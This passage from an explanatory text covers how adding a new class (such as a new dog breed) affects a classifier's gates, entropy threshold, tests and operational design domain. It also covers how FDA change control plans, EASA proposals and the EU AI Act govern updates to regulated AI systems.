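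- **Gate boundaries.** The breed gate must learn to pass hounds. The earlier gates usually need no change, since a hound is already a dog and an animal. If the new class were the wolf, the dog gate would have to accept it too, and "dog" would no longer describe the gate.
- **Threshold.** A further class changes the possible range of entropy. For MonuMAI, a fifth style would raise the maximum from 1.39 to ln 5, or 1.61. The old threshold may therefore reject a different share of known pictures, and the developers have to recalibrate it.
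- **Tests.** In the stored collection, a hound picture that used to count as a correct rejection now needs the answer "Estonian hound". The developers should also check the beagles, because the new class may take some of their answers.
- **Written ODD.** The list of breeds, the borderline cases and the explanation for users all need revision. Until the developers update the document, the app will answer for a breed that its specification excludes.

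The label counts in the Joda experiments are a poor guide to when a breed is ready, because fifty labels may be enough for an easily recognised dog but too few for one that resembles a beagle. A safer criterion is whether the new version recognises enough hounds in a separate sample, including hounds that the old version accepted, without missing too many beagles.

### Rules on changes to regulated systems

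The developers of a dog app can make any of these changes whenever they like, but makers of medical devices, aircraft systems and some other products must first find out whether a change requires new approval.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise planned changes together with the device. The agency issued final guidance on these predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan describes the changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and includes a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them. The protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make the authorised changes without a new submission for each one.

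For a retinopathy classifier, a plan might allow the manufacturer to recalibrate the image-quality gate for a new camera, as long as sensitivity stays above a stated level on a specified test set. The plan probably could not cover adding a new disease, such as glaucoma, because the FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. The guidance therefore suits recalibration better than open-ended discovery of new classes, which nobody can describe in advance.

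In European aviation, the detailed rules are still proposals. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so it doesn't cover a gate that keeps learning in service. EASA asks applicants to identify the data they need to record in operation and use them for continuous safety assessment. Applicants should also set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold, monitor events in service and resolve any problems they find. Labelled samples and a control chart of rejection rates could provide some of the evidence for these checks. The proposed Issue 03 and the two-stage rulemaking described earlier may change these details.

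The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write a post-market monitoring plan and to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A log of rejections can contribute to this monitoring, but it leaves out the classifier's errors on the pictures it accepted, and those errors may cause the most harm.

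The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aviation mostly follows EASA's rules instead.

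The Act also has a provision that resembles the FDA's plans. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in the technical documentation and included them in the initial assessment. Adding an unplanned class could count as substantial if it affected compliance or altered the intended purpose. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally come under them only after a significant design change, so a large enough update could bring an older classifier under the Act for the first time.
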